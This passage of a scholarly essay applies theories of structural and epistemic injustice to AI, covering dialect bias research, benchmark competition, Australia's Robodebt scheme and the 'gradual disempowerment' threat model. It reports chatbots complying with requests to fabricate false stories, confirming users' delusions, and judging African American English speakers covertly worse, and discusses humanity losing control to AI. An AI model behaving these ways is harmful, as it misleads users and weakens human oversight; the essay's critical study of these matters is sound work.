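The women at Cornell found a name for their experience because they met and compared stories. Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl worry that algorithmic profiling removes opportunities to make such comparisons. Everyone who reads a newspaper sees the same job advertisements, but a website can show each visitor different ones. A woman who never sees the advertisements for engineering jobs doesn't know she is missing them, and neither do other women in her position. Milano and Prunkl call this epistemic fragmentation. According to Mollema's summary, it hinders people from applying existing concepts to their own experience and from producing new ones.

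However, the woman in this example has the concept of sex discrimination. She lacks evidence that it applies to her, which outsiders can sometimes supply. In 2016 ProPublica reporters bought a housing advertisement on Facebook and found that they could hide it from Black, Hispanic and Asian American users. Six years later Meta settled a federal case by agreeing to change how it delivered housing advertisements. A better test of Milano and Prunkl's claim would let some groups of users compare what they see and prevent other groups from doing so. If the users who compared readily recognized discrimination, they had been missing evidence, but if they struggled to describe the pattern, they may also have been missing a concept.

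### Repeating, fabricating and misunderstanding

Kay and colleagues think generative AI needs its own account of epistemic injustice because it produces statements that people treat as testimony. They describe four kinds of injustice. A model can *amplify* testimonial injustice by repeating prejudiced falsehoods from its training data, and people can *manipulate* it into fabricating new ones. *Hermeneutical ignorance* occurs when a model misrepresents experiences it has too little information about. *Access injustice* occurs when a model gives some groups worse information than others.

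Kay and colleagues take their evidence for amplification from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In January 2023 NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false stories, including the claim that parents of children killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting were actors. The GPT-3.5 version complied with 80 of the requests, and GPT-4 complied with all 100 two months later. These models are now more than three years old, and Kay and colleagues admit that the study only simulated misinformation. They also say that the injustice requires people to believe the algorithm over the person it discredits, which NewsGuard didn't test. Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had about 2,200 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. On average their belief fell by about a fifth, and it had not recovered two months later.

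Assigning blame for manipulation often doesn't require structural theory. When users of the message board 4chan circulated instructions for making racist images with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, they were plainly culpable, and Microsoft may have been negligent. A harder case is the doubt that deepfakes cast on genuine recordings. An American candidate for Congress claimed that the video of George Floyd's murder was fake. Someone can discredit a witness this way without using AI, as long as people know that AI could have made the recording.

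Kay and colleagues illustrate ignorance with pictures from the image generator Midjourney in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors pose for group selfies with the same broad, modern American smile. They illustrate access with a study that asked GPT-3.5 about airstrikes in different languages. The model gave higher death tolls for Israeli airstrikes when asked in Arabic than in Hebrew, and in one case it was more likely to deny in Hebrew that an airstrike had happened. Researchers could easily repeat that study with current models. They would also need to find out whether readers accept the figures, since a reader who checks a newspaper may not be harmed.

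### How models judge dialect

The best measurements concern dialect. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, so researchers can measure what it associates with a speaker without asking it directly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models texts in African American English and Standard American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The researchers prompted the models to describe the speaker, without mentioning race, and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

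The adjectives that models associated most strongly with African American English were more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments since 1933. Models also linked its speakers less with jobs such as professor and economist, and chose the death penalty for them more often in hypothetical murder trials. But most of the models gave very favourable answers when the researchers asked directly about African Americans. Training with human feedback had widened this gap by improving the models' answers about race without changing their associations with the dialect. Texts in Appalachian English or with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard English can't fully explain it.

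The training process is a likely cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports estimates that African American English makes up as little as 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites research finding that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were about 4 percent less accurate on average with texts in African American English and tended to give them lower scores.

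*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models, from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI, on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the tweets were rated separately, the standard version did better on nearly every trait, though most of the gaps were small or moderate. The gap for articulateness was between 0.59 and 0.69 standard deviations. When the models rated both versions together, as software that ranks applicants might, the gaps mostly grew, by 52 percent on average for DeepSeek's model. Some other versions of Meta's model did not show a consistent increase.

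Naming the dialects often widened the gaps in side-by-side comparisons, which Kondapally and colleagues present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues' 2024 result. But the earlier study asked openly about African Americans, while the later prompts named the dialect, and developers may have trained models to be careful about the first and not the second. The later study also had models rate tweets rather than people. Its largest gaps were in articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which are partly judgments about how formal a text is. Training Meta's model to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but had mixed results when it compared them.

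A study of housing comes closer to Sandy's situation. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, used 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, and ten models whose internal numbers are public. The prompts presented the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, such as "risky", they calculated

*q* = log *P*(adjective | dialect) − log *P*(adjective | Standard American English),

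with an adjustment for the length of the adjective. If a model gives "risky" a probability of 2 percent after one version and 1 percent after the other, *q* is log 2, or about 0.69.

All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and Pidgin did worst overall. The models rated Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, above Standard American English for tenants, but rated it less favorably as the relationship became closer. Both Nigerian varieties indicate the same nationality, so the difference in their ratings suggests that models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to its speakers' identity, as Anderson's argument about grammar would predict. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences and only two native speakers checked them, and the study measured probabilities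 rather than decisions about real tenants.

### Can a model disbelieve anyone?

Lockwood (2026) states in *Equity Bias* that AI systems themselves commit testimonial injustice. In Fricker's account, though, a listener doubts a speaker because of prejudice, and it isn't obvious that raising the probability of the word "risky" counts as doubting someone. Mollema calls AI systems "quasi-knowers", which process information without understanding it. If he is right, the prejudice comes from the people whose writing trained the model, and the clerk who trusts its output withholds credibility.

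That answer fails when there is no clerk. Suppose a letting agency's software scores tenants' messages and automatically puts those with low scores at the bottom of the queue. A tenant writes in African American English that her heating has failed, and no human sees the message for two weeks. Anderson's structural version covers this case, since the agency's procedure gives the tenant's word less weight because of how she writes. Her complaint holds whether or not the model has beliefs, though that does affect whom she can blame.

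This is a testimonial injustice only if the tenant told the agency something. Lockwood's example is recruitment software that ranks minority candidates below equally qualified others. Unless the software discounted what the candidates said about themselves, they suffered ordinary discrimination, and calling it epistemic adds little.

None of the dialect experiments tested whether a model accepts a claim, so they don't settle the matter. Being rated less articulate often leads to being disbelieved, but the two are different. Researchers could give a model the message about the heating in both dialects and ask it whether to send an engineer or demand proof first. They could then show the model's advice to letting agents and see how many followed it.

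### Writing about Diwali

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email requesting two weeks' leave. Randomly selected participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

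Suggestions made up 53 percent of the Indians' text on average and 42 percent of the Americans'. The Indians finished 35 percent faster and the Americans 30 percent faster. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, and the Indians moved more towards the Americans than the other way round. The reported significance of this increase is probably too high, because the 6,960 comparisons came from only 472 texts. In a separate test, a simple program identified the writer's country from the email 83 percent of the time without suggestions but only 60 percent with them. Always guessing "India" would have scored 55 percent. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

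The content changed less clearly. Three Indian participants who received suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and none of those without suggestions did, but Christmas was about equally popular in both groups. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while an essay written with suggestions described family gatherings, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

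This is evidence that the writing style changed, but it doesn't show that a concept was lost. Nobody tested whether the second writer had forgotten Laxmi, and she could presumably still have told a friend about the worship. But style can matter too. Mollema cites the philosopher José Medina, who holds that people can also suffer hermeneutical injustice when others fail to understand *how* they express themselves. To show this kind of injustice, a study would have to follow writers for months, then ask them to write without suggestions, and test whether readers had begun to find the older style odd or hard to follow.

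In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) think it is a mistake to treat such problems as epistemic. Even Agarwal and colleagues grant that the generic descriptions of Diwali were not incorrect. Families celebrate it differently, so it isn't clear who could decide which description is accurate, and accurate descriptions can demean people too. Engelmann and Susser instead use the philosopher Nancy Fraser's standard of whether people can take part in society as equals. On this view, the important question about the leave email is whether an Indian employee has to sound American to be taken seriously. Their argument works less well for Kathryn, whose main complaint was that the score was false.

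### Concepts at the margin

Mollema fears a more lasting loss, which he calls generative hermeneutical erasure. His main example is the Akan people of Ghana, for whom *okra* is what gives life to the body and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 he asked ChatGPT what gives life to the body and how fatherhood shapes children, and its answers used neither concept. He accepts that ChatGPT can define the words, but worries that because it never uses them unprompted, people who rely on it will gradually stop thinking in these terms. He also considers the objection that cultures have much in common, and replies that models reinforce what cultures share and neglect what is distinctive.

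A few questions to a chatbot reveal only its default answers. Akan speakers also learn these ideas from relatives and at ceremonies, where chatbots may have little influence. Mollema's claim would gain support if, over several years, young Ghanaians who used chatbots heavily lost familiarity with such concepts faster than similar people who didn't. His other example, the Chinese model DeepSeek's refusal to identify the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, looks more like deliberate censorship than statistical neglect.

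### Help with being heard

The same technology can help people describe what has happened to them. Kay and colleagues propose using it to create new concepts and to search for testimonial injustice on a large scale, and there is already some evidence of more modest benefits. In 2024 Johanna Habicht and colleagues compared 28 mental health services in England, some of which let people refer themselves through an AI chatbot. Referrals rose by 15 percent at services with the chatbot, compared with 6 percent at the others. Among people from ethnic minorities, referrals to services with the chatbot rose by 29 percent. This suggests that some people will tell a chatbot things they would not tell a receptionist, although several of the researchers worked for the chatbot's maker and the study was not randomized.

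A chatbot could also have given Carmita Wood the term "sexual harassment" if the term had existed. But it can pass on a concept from its training data much more easily than it can help people discover that they have something in common, as the women at Cornell did. A worker who privately describes her boss's behaviour to a chatbot may learn what to call it without learning that three of her colleagues have had the same conversation.

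Language models can also supply the standard grammar that, on Anderson's account, makes people more credible. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim studied more than 500,000 complaints to the American consumer finance regulator and found that those probably written with a language model were more likely to win some form of relief. People who use such tools may have had stronger cases or more persistence to begin with. If the tools do make up for lost credibility, the gain should be largest for people who would otherwise have written in a stigmatised dialect, though they would be getting a fairer hearing by giving up the way they normally write.

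## Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice in AI harms, from 2021

Young classed both Sandy's search for a home and the seamstress's low wages as structural injustice, and writers on AI have added underpaid data workers and over-policed districts. In 2021 the political theorist Maeve McKeown began to divide this category. She argued that powerful agents could end many of these injustices but don't, and that they actively keep some of them going.

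### Three tests

In a chapter of her collection with Browne, McKeown distinguishes pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice by asking whether people can foresee an injustice, whether any agent can remedy it, and whether powerful agents maintain it because they benefit.

| Type | Foreseeable? | Can some agent remedy it? | Do powerful agents maintain it for gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | No | No | No |
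| Avoidable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deliberate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations, so the list leaves out five. Most of those make little sense, but an injustice that everyone can foresee and nobody can remedy is a real possibility. McKeown's candidate for a pure injustice is climate change, because stopping it may require replacing an economic system that depends on growth. But scientists have predicted it for decades, so it fails her condition that a pure injustice be unforeseeable. She seems to care more about whether anyone can remedy an injustice than whether anyone could foresee it. She doubts that any pure cases exist, and notes that states and companies could do much more about the climate than they do.

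### The teacher's grade

To use the typology, we need to know who has power. McKeown takes her account of power from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, who gives the example of a teacher grading her students. The students behave in class because they know she will grade them, so she doesn't have to threaten anyone. But her grades give her this power only because parents, universities and employers take them seriously. Wartenberg calls the outsiders whose cooperation supports a powerful agent a *social alignment*. The alignment also constrains the teacher, because parents expect good results and the school checks her grading.

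Wartenberg's account also suggests how people can resist. A tenant can try to persuade the courts or the government to stop supporting her landlord. She can help form a *countering alignment*, such as a tenants' union that organises rent strikes. Public housing would be an *alternative alignment*, because she could get a home without depending on the landlord. McKeown combines this account with Margaret Archer's theory of structure.

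### Housing and sweatshops

McKeown classes the lack of affordable housing as avoidable. Landlords profit from high rents, which foreseeably price out poor tenants, though they gain nothing from the homelessness that results. Governments could intervene. Her evidence comes from the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who studied evictions in Milwaukee. In American housing courts, 90 percent of landlords have lawyers, compared with 10 percent of tenants. A programme that gave families in the South Bronx legal aid from 2005 to 2008 prevented eviction in 86 percent of cases. Desmond also proposes housing vouchers for all low-income families.

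These figures suggest that many evictions are avoidable, but they are weaker evidence about the housing shortage. A lawyer can keep a family in its apartment without adding to the city's supply of homes.

McKeown considers sweatshops a deliberate injustice. Multinational clothing companies lobby governments, write their industry's standards and adopt weak codes of conduct, and she argues that they do so to keep labour cheap. One might object that they can't fully control the result, because many other agents also influence it. She replies that trying to preserve an injustice can deserve blame even if the attempt fails.

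McKeown agrees with Young that ordinary people share a political responsibility without being to blame, but holds powerful agents *morally* responsible if they maintain an injustice or fail to remedy one when they could. In a review of Browne and McKeown, the philosopher Tamara Jugov connects such arguments with Martha Nussbaum's objection to Young, which she applies to states and political elites.

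### Intention and history

Vittorio Bufacchi admires the book that McKeown built on this typology, but in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?* (2024) he thinks it relies on an idea of intention that she never analyses. He points out that the three types seem to differ in how far the powerful intend the result, and cites Michael Bratman's distinction between what people intend and what they do intentionally. Suppose a landlord evicts a family to renovate, knowing that they will become homeless but wishing they wouldn't. On this view he makes them homeless intentionally, although he doesn't intend it. McKeown doesn't say which sense a deliberate injustice requires. If acting intentionally is enough, many avoidable injustices become deliberate.

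Bufacchi also objects that she leaves injustice undefined. She follows Young in holding that oppression prevents people from fulfilling their potential, but he says he has never met anyone who has fulfilled theirs. His criticism is fair, because the three tests sort injustices but can't establish that something is unjust. They need to be combined with conditions like Wolff's.

He is less convincing when he says that McKeown divides people into the powerful and the powerless, since in her chapter the teacher has power over her students but not over their parents. He makes a better point, taken from Keith Dowding, that a group can be powerful when its members are not. If conservatives hold six of the nine seats on the US Supreme Court, they can win every ideological case, but each of them still has only one vote. Similarly, landlords as a group could bring rents down, but one landlord who charges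 less helps his own tenants and hardly affects the market. The government is therefore a better candidate than any landlord for an agent that could remedy the shortage.

Bufacchi's broader worry is that bringing intention back turns structural injustice into personal injustice. Bulgan and Gentile (2024), in *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory*, report a similar doubt from Rossella De Bernardi, who asks whether an injustice is still structural if particular agents can cause or change it. McKeown could reply that clothing companies, with support from states, banks and consumers, exploit poverty they didn't create alone. That seems right, but then "deliberate" describes what the companies do, not the whole injustice.

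Another way to classify structural injustices is by their history. Nuti (2024), in *Towards a Pluralistic Account of Structural Injustice*, distinguishes groups that past laws openly excluded, such as women and gay people, from groups without such a history, such as homeless people and military veterans. Veterans may end up poor because of slow benefit procedures, cuts to services and a shortage of health care. Changing those processes may be enough to help them. For women, a remedy must also address old exclusions that continue by other means. Nuti's third category is nations, which may have suffered colonial rule. Their members usually want the nation to survive, so redress must not dissolve it. She places these groups on a spectrum because some, such as African Americans, don't fit neatly into one category.

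Nuti describes her typology and McKeown's as complementary. Hers helps decide what a remedy must change, while McKeown's helps decide who must provide it.

### Competing for scores

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. AI developers compete for high scores because public leaderboards rank models by them, and investors, buyers, journalists and regulators notice the results. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that this competition is an avoidable structural injustice.

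Branford and Kraft find four of Young's five faces of oppression in AI benchmarking. Researchers everywhere work to raise scores, but mainly rich companies can turn the improvements into products, and Branford and Kraft call this exploitation. Institutions that can't afford enough computing power are marginalised. Even skilled researchers are powerless in one respect, because they have to compete on terms they didn't set. Branford and Kraft also allege cultural imperialism, because elite Western institutions create most of the popular tests, which then pass for neutral standards.

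Some of the evidence is about the quality of the tests. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or no definition. Nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Kraft and two colleagues analyzed 20 question-answering benchmarks and found that several had too many questions about men and Western places.

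Branford and Kraft call the injustice avoidable, though it looks pure at first because nobody planned the competition and most researchers mean well. They argue that the harms are now foreseeable and that the leading companies could change how the field evaluates models. They note that OpenAI has published evidence that leading models had already been exposed to problems from SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark. OpenAI has stopped using the version it examined. One large company can therefore weaken a benchmark's authority, though it would need its rivals' cooperation to establish a fairer benchmark.

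Branford and Kraft don't call the injustice deliberate, because nobody set up the system to cause harm. But McKeown's test concerns why powerful agents maintain a system now, not why it began. Two of their examples are more troubling, though they look like ordinary faults of particular companies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and kept this quiet until it released its o3 model. It had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the company's results for Llama 4 had been "fudged a little bit". Calling the whole injustice deliberate would require evidence that companies protect the present system because it keeps others out.

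It is also debatable who suffers an injustice here. A small laboratory that can't keep up resembles a shopkeeper who loses trade to online competitors. People who speak a language that the popular tests don't cover have a stronger complaint, because developers have less reason to make models work well in it. Branford and Kraft explain how this could happen but don't measure how often it does. They want tests designed for particular uses, with the people affected helping to decide what counts as a good result. But they warn that websites where the public votes on models' answers may give companies free labour.

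### Data work and policing

Sharma calls mining for AI avoidable because people have reported on its harms for years. Those reports make the harms foreseeable, but they don't show that AI developers, who use so little of the cobalt, can remedy them.

The case for calling data labour at least an avoidable injustice is stronger, since the price in OpenAI's contract with Sama suggests that the contract could have covered higher wages. Calling it deliberate requires more evidence, such as proof that a buyer moved its work to escape a union or lobbied to avoid liability. The Nairobi moderators allege that Meta told its next contractor not to hire them. If a court finds that Meta did so, and that it wanted to keep workers from organising, Sharma's claim that data labour is a deliberate injustice would fit that case.

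With predictive policing, researchers would first have to show that a feedback loop exists in a particular city. If it does, the injustice is probably avoidable. In 2016, Lum and Isaac gave police departments good reason to expect such loops, and a year later Ensign and colleagues published a way to correct for them. A company that concealed a loop to keep selling its software would make the injustice deliberate. In either case, on Nuti's account, removing the software may not be enough, because racist policing also shaped the records and habits that remain.

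### Robodebt

In most of these cases, it is unclear what the powerful agents knew. Much more is known about Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, because a royal commission investigated it. Royal commissions are public inquiries that can compel witnesses to testify.

The scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with the figures their employers gave the tax office. The law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax figures often covered a whole year. If someone didn't explain a mismatch, for example with old payslips, the system simply divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights, without using machine learning.

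Suppose a hotel employs Mia all year but has work for her for only half of it. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. In the other 13 she has no work and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. Mia has claimed what she was entitled to, so she owes nothing.

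The system divides her A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. Her benefit should then have been

500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50.

The agency concludes that it overpaid Mia by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, and demands A$5,850. Some people also had to pay a 10 percent fee. If Mia had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the result would have been correct, so the method was most likely to go wrong for people with irregular work.

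Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. In late 2014 staff at the Department of Social Services, including a lawyer, advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The 2015 cabinet proposal said that no new legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging. After complaints spread in early 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. In 2018 a law firm sent the department draft advice that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

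In September 2019 the government's solicitor-general reached the same conclusion. Two months later the government stopped raising debts from averages alone and conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million and found that the government had unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million, which it was refunding separately.

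The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard evidence about people who had killed themselves after receiving demands. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who proposed the scheme and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department that ran the scheme, had known that the promised savings depended on averaging but had stayed silent about the misleading proposal.

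In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times in all. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes had referred to it. After an official inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest, the commission reconsidered and opened an investigation in February 2025. That September the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

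### Was Robodebt structural?

The harm was foreseeable from the start, and the government showed in November 2019 that it could stop the practice quickly. It also stood to benefit, because the scheme was supposed to save more than a billion dollars. Robodebt was therefore at least avoidable. Whether it was deliberate depends on how one resolves the ambiguity that Bufacchi identified. Ministers wanted savings, and there is little sign that they wanted to charge people who owed nothing. But anyone who continued after reading the legal advice accepted those wrongful charges for the sake of the savings. On Bratman's distinction, they brought the charges about intentionally, even if they didn't intend them.

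There is a good case that it was not structural at all. Young defines structural injustice as arising from people who mostly act within accepted rules, but averaging broke the law. Investigators traced decisions to named officials, and one honest sentence in the cabinet proposal might have prevented the scheme. Individual blame explains much more here than in Sandy's case.

However, the culprits' actions do not fully explain the harm. Several ministers in turn ran the scheme without ending it, so replacing one of them was not enough to stop it. The government could also have asked parliament to legalise averaging. If parliament had agreed, Mia would have faced the same demand for A$5,850, but the officials would have broken no law. Her position would have been close to that of Toni, the care worker trapped by lawful benefit rules.

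The structure also explains who was at risk. Salaried people who never claimed benefits had no reason to worry about averaging. Many claimants had uneven earnings, no old payslips and no lawyer, and the scheme required them to prove the government wrong. Particular people were mainly at fault for the unlawful demands, but they could keep making them for years because the claimants were in such a weak position.

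### How cases change type

A case can move from one type to another as people learn more. A hospital that kept using the health-risk software unchanged after the 2019 study left an avoidable injustice in place. If it did so because caring for fewer sick patients saved money, the injustice became deliberate. New abilities, such as the correction for policing data, can also change a case's type.

An organisation can try to avoid blame by not finding out, as it can under Browne's test of traceability, and the department that left its legal advice in draft may have done this. The test should therefore be what an agent could have discovered with reasonable effort.

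If an injustice really is pure, nobody deserves blame for it, but people still share a responsibility to investigate it and to create institutions that could act. For example, they might give a regulator the data it needs to detect a feedback loop. If the injustice is avoidable, the agents who can remedy it must do so, and the fact that others contributed too doesn't excuse them. Other people should mainly put pressure on those agents. If the injustice is deliberate, the agents who maintain it for gain should also stop, accept blame and compensate the victims, though they are unlikely to do so voluntarily.

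Mara Marin therefore worries, as Bulgan and Gentile explain, that McKeown relies too much on the powerful to bring about change. Robodebt supports her concern. Advice from the government's lawyers in 2014 did not stop the scheme. Claimants published their stories online, Victoria Legal Aid took Amato's case to court, and a private law firm organised the class action. In Wartenberg's terms, they built a countering alignment. David Owen, another of McKeown's commentators, adds that the people worst affected should be central in deciding what such campaigns demand. Otherwise, well-meaning outsiders may organise a boycott that puts sweatshop workers out of work.

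## Whether the theory extends to the disempowerment of humanity, from 2025

Australians could fight Robodebt partly because their government still needed them as voters, taxpayers and staff. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if governments and companies no longer needed people for much. They argue that humanity could then gradually lose control of its future, without anyone planning it or any AI system seizing power. That might be a structural injustice affecting all of humanity. But Young's theory is about groups who suffer while others do well, so it may not cover a loss that everyone shares.

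### Systems that need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because these systems depend on them. A company has to offer wages that workers will accept and make things that customers want. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so even a dictator can't ignore them completely. A way of life that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to die out with its followers. People therefore have explicit control through votes and purchases, and implicit control through being needed.

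AI could weaken both. Suppose a bank lets AI make its lending decisions and earns more than rivals that keep human managers. The rivals copy it or lose business. Ministries, newspapers and armies face similar pressure, and each replacement makes sense to the people who decide on it. After enough replacements, a strike no longer stops production, and the state gets most of its money from AI companies instead of wage earners. Losses in one area also add to losses in the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for lighter rules, and a public that gets its news and entertainment from AI may come to see the change as normal.

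Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may be richer than they are today, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even what they need to live. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent when people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of regaining it. By this standard, humanity could be permanently disempowered while remaining numerous and prosperous, with parliaments that no longer decide anything important.

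### Doubts about the forecast

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes whose author calls them very rough, gives the most detailed economic reply. People who lose their wages may still have income from land, shares or businesses, and AI can invest the proceeds for them. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to human owners, and if they do earn money, governments can tax it. Owners' spending would also still influence which films and news AI produces. But only a small fraction of people own much capital, so the author expects power to become concentrated among a few people. The author estimates that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AI with unintended goals, is ten times more likely than a future in which developers make AI do what they intend and everybody still loses power.

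Jonathan Wolff's chapter for Browne and McKeown gives some reason to agree, although it isn't about AI. Wolff thinks structural injustice tends to get worse through a kind of evolutionary drift. All social practices have unintended effects. Powerful people change a practice when these effects hurt them, but may not even notice effects that hurt others. If he is right, presidents and the owners of AI companies would probably tolerate workers losing influence but act once their own influence was at risk.

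They might still act too late. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a world with about twenty leading AI companies, where people who hand more decisions to slightly unreliable AI gain an advantage over their neighbours and come to believe that this is harmless. Suppose a company's share of the wealth that humans control rises from 10 to 20 percent, while that wealth falls from 90 to 30 percent of the total. The company has gained on its human rivals, but its share of total wealth has fallen from 9 to 6 percent.

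Another objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaving out social conflict and organised resistance. He also thinks that what people believe about AI matters as much as what AI can do. A bank can fail just because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation that AI will take over could cause an upheaval long before AI can run an economy. This makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that people would win the conflict.

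Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI models, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states with little reason to look after citizens whose work they don't depend on. It claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are well above the world average. Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative disempowerment, since its citizens receive generous public benefits but can't vote the government out.

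*Is Progress Inevitable?* points instead to Norway, Canada, Australia and Botswana, which have great natural wealth and have kept inclusive institutions. Its author knows of basically no country that became less liberal after discovering such wealth. But Norway still needs nurses, teachers and taxpayers, and no oil state has ever managed without human work. We therefore can't infer from either set of examples what a state would do if it no longer needed that work.

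### Evidence from chatbot users

Most of this is about the future, but researchers can already study how people hand decisions over to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations and rate the risk that Claude would distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over their personal decisions. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot.

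Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two dangers was rarer, but still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Signs of actual damage were less common. In 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample), users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018 percent (roughly 270), users had done something they later regretted, such as sending a message that Claude had written. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in those about software.

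Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated these conversations more favorably than average. But people who rate conversations may not be typical users, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the rise came from changes in Claude, in its users, or in how much users were willing to confide.

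The true rates of damage may be higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may not go back and say so. The ratings may also be unreliable. The AI rater came within one level of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but on a four-level scale that is a loose test of agreement. The study covers only one company's chatbot. Two of the study's four authors were at that company when they wrote it, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

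Even exact figures would not measure the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Sharma and colleagues consider someone disempowered if her beliefs are inaccurate or her judgments and actions don't reflect her own values. A factory worker could have none of these problems and still have no influence, because the factory no longer needs her. A nurse who lets Claude write all her love letters could count as disempowered, yet she can still vote and go on strike. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more structural and more permanent than what they measured.

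One of the study's examples suggests how the two might connect. A resident who wants to save a forest asks an AI system to write her comment for a public consultation, and the comment misstates her view. This hardly matters if it happens once. But if ten thousand residents used the same model and it softened all their objections in the same way, the council would no longer know what residents wanted. To detect this, researchers would have to compare what whole groups believe with what they submit, which the study did not attempt.

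### Who gains if everyone loses?

Kulveit and colleagues write about risk rather than justice, and neither Young nor Wolff discusses humanity as a whole losing control. Applying Young's and Wolff's definitions to that case therefore goes beyond what any of these writers claimed.

Young's definition requires that the process threatening some groups also benefit others. In the early stages, the people who own AI companies, data centres and other capital would benefit. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and workers receive 60 and owners 40. AI then triples production to 300, but total wages fall to 30. Owners now receive 270, while workers have lost half their income and most of their bargaining power. If nearly everyone involved has acted within accepted rules, this is an ordinary structural injustice. Young's theory therefore already covers extreme concentration of power, which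 critics of the forecast consider the more likely outcome.

If the owners later lose control as well, the AI systems might benefit, but only if they have interests, and nobody knows whether any AI system does. People alive during the transition might also benefit, by enjoying the new wealth while those born later suffer the loss of control.

Disempowerment might also benefit nobody. Wolff argues that not every harmful structure is unjust, and gives the example of households that burn fallen wood from a forest and together pollute the air. Nobody sells the wood, so nobody profits from the pollution. The situation would be much the same if every company and country adopted AI for fear of falling behind, and all of them ended up powerless.

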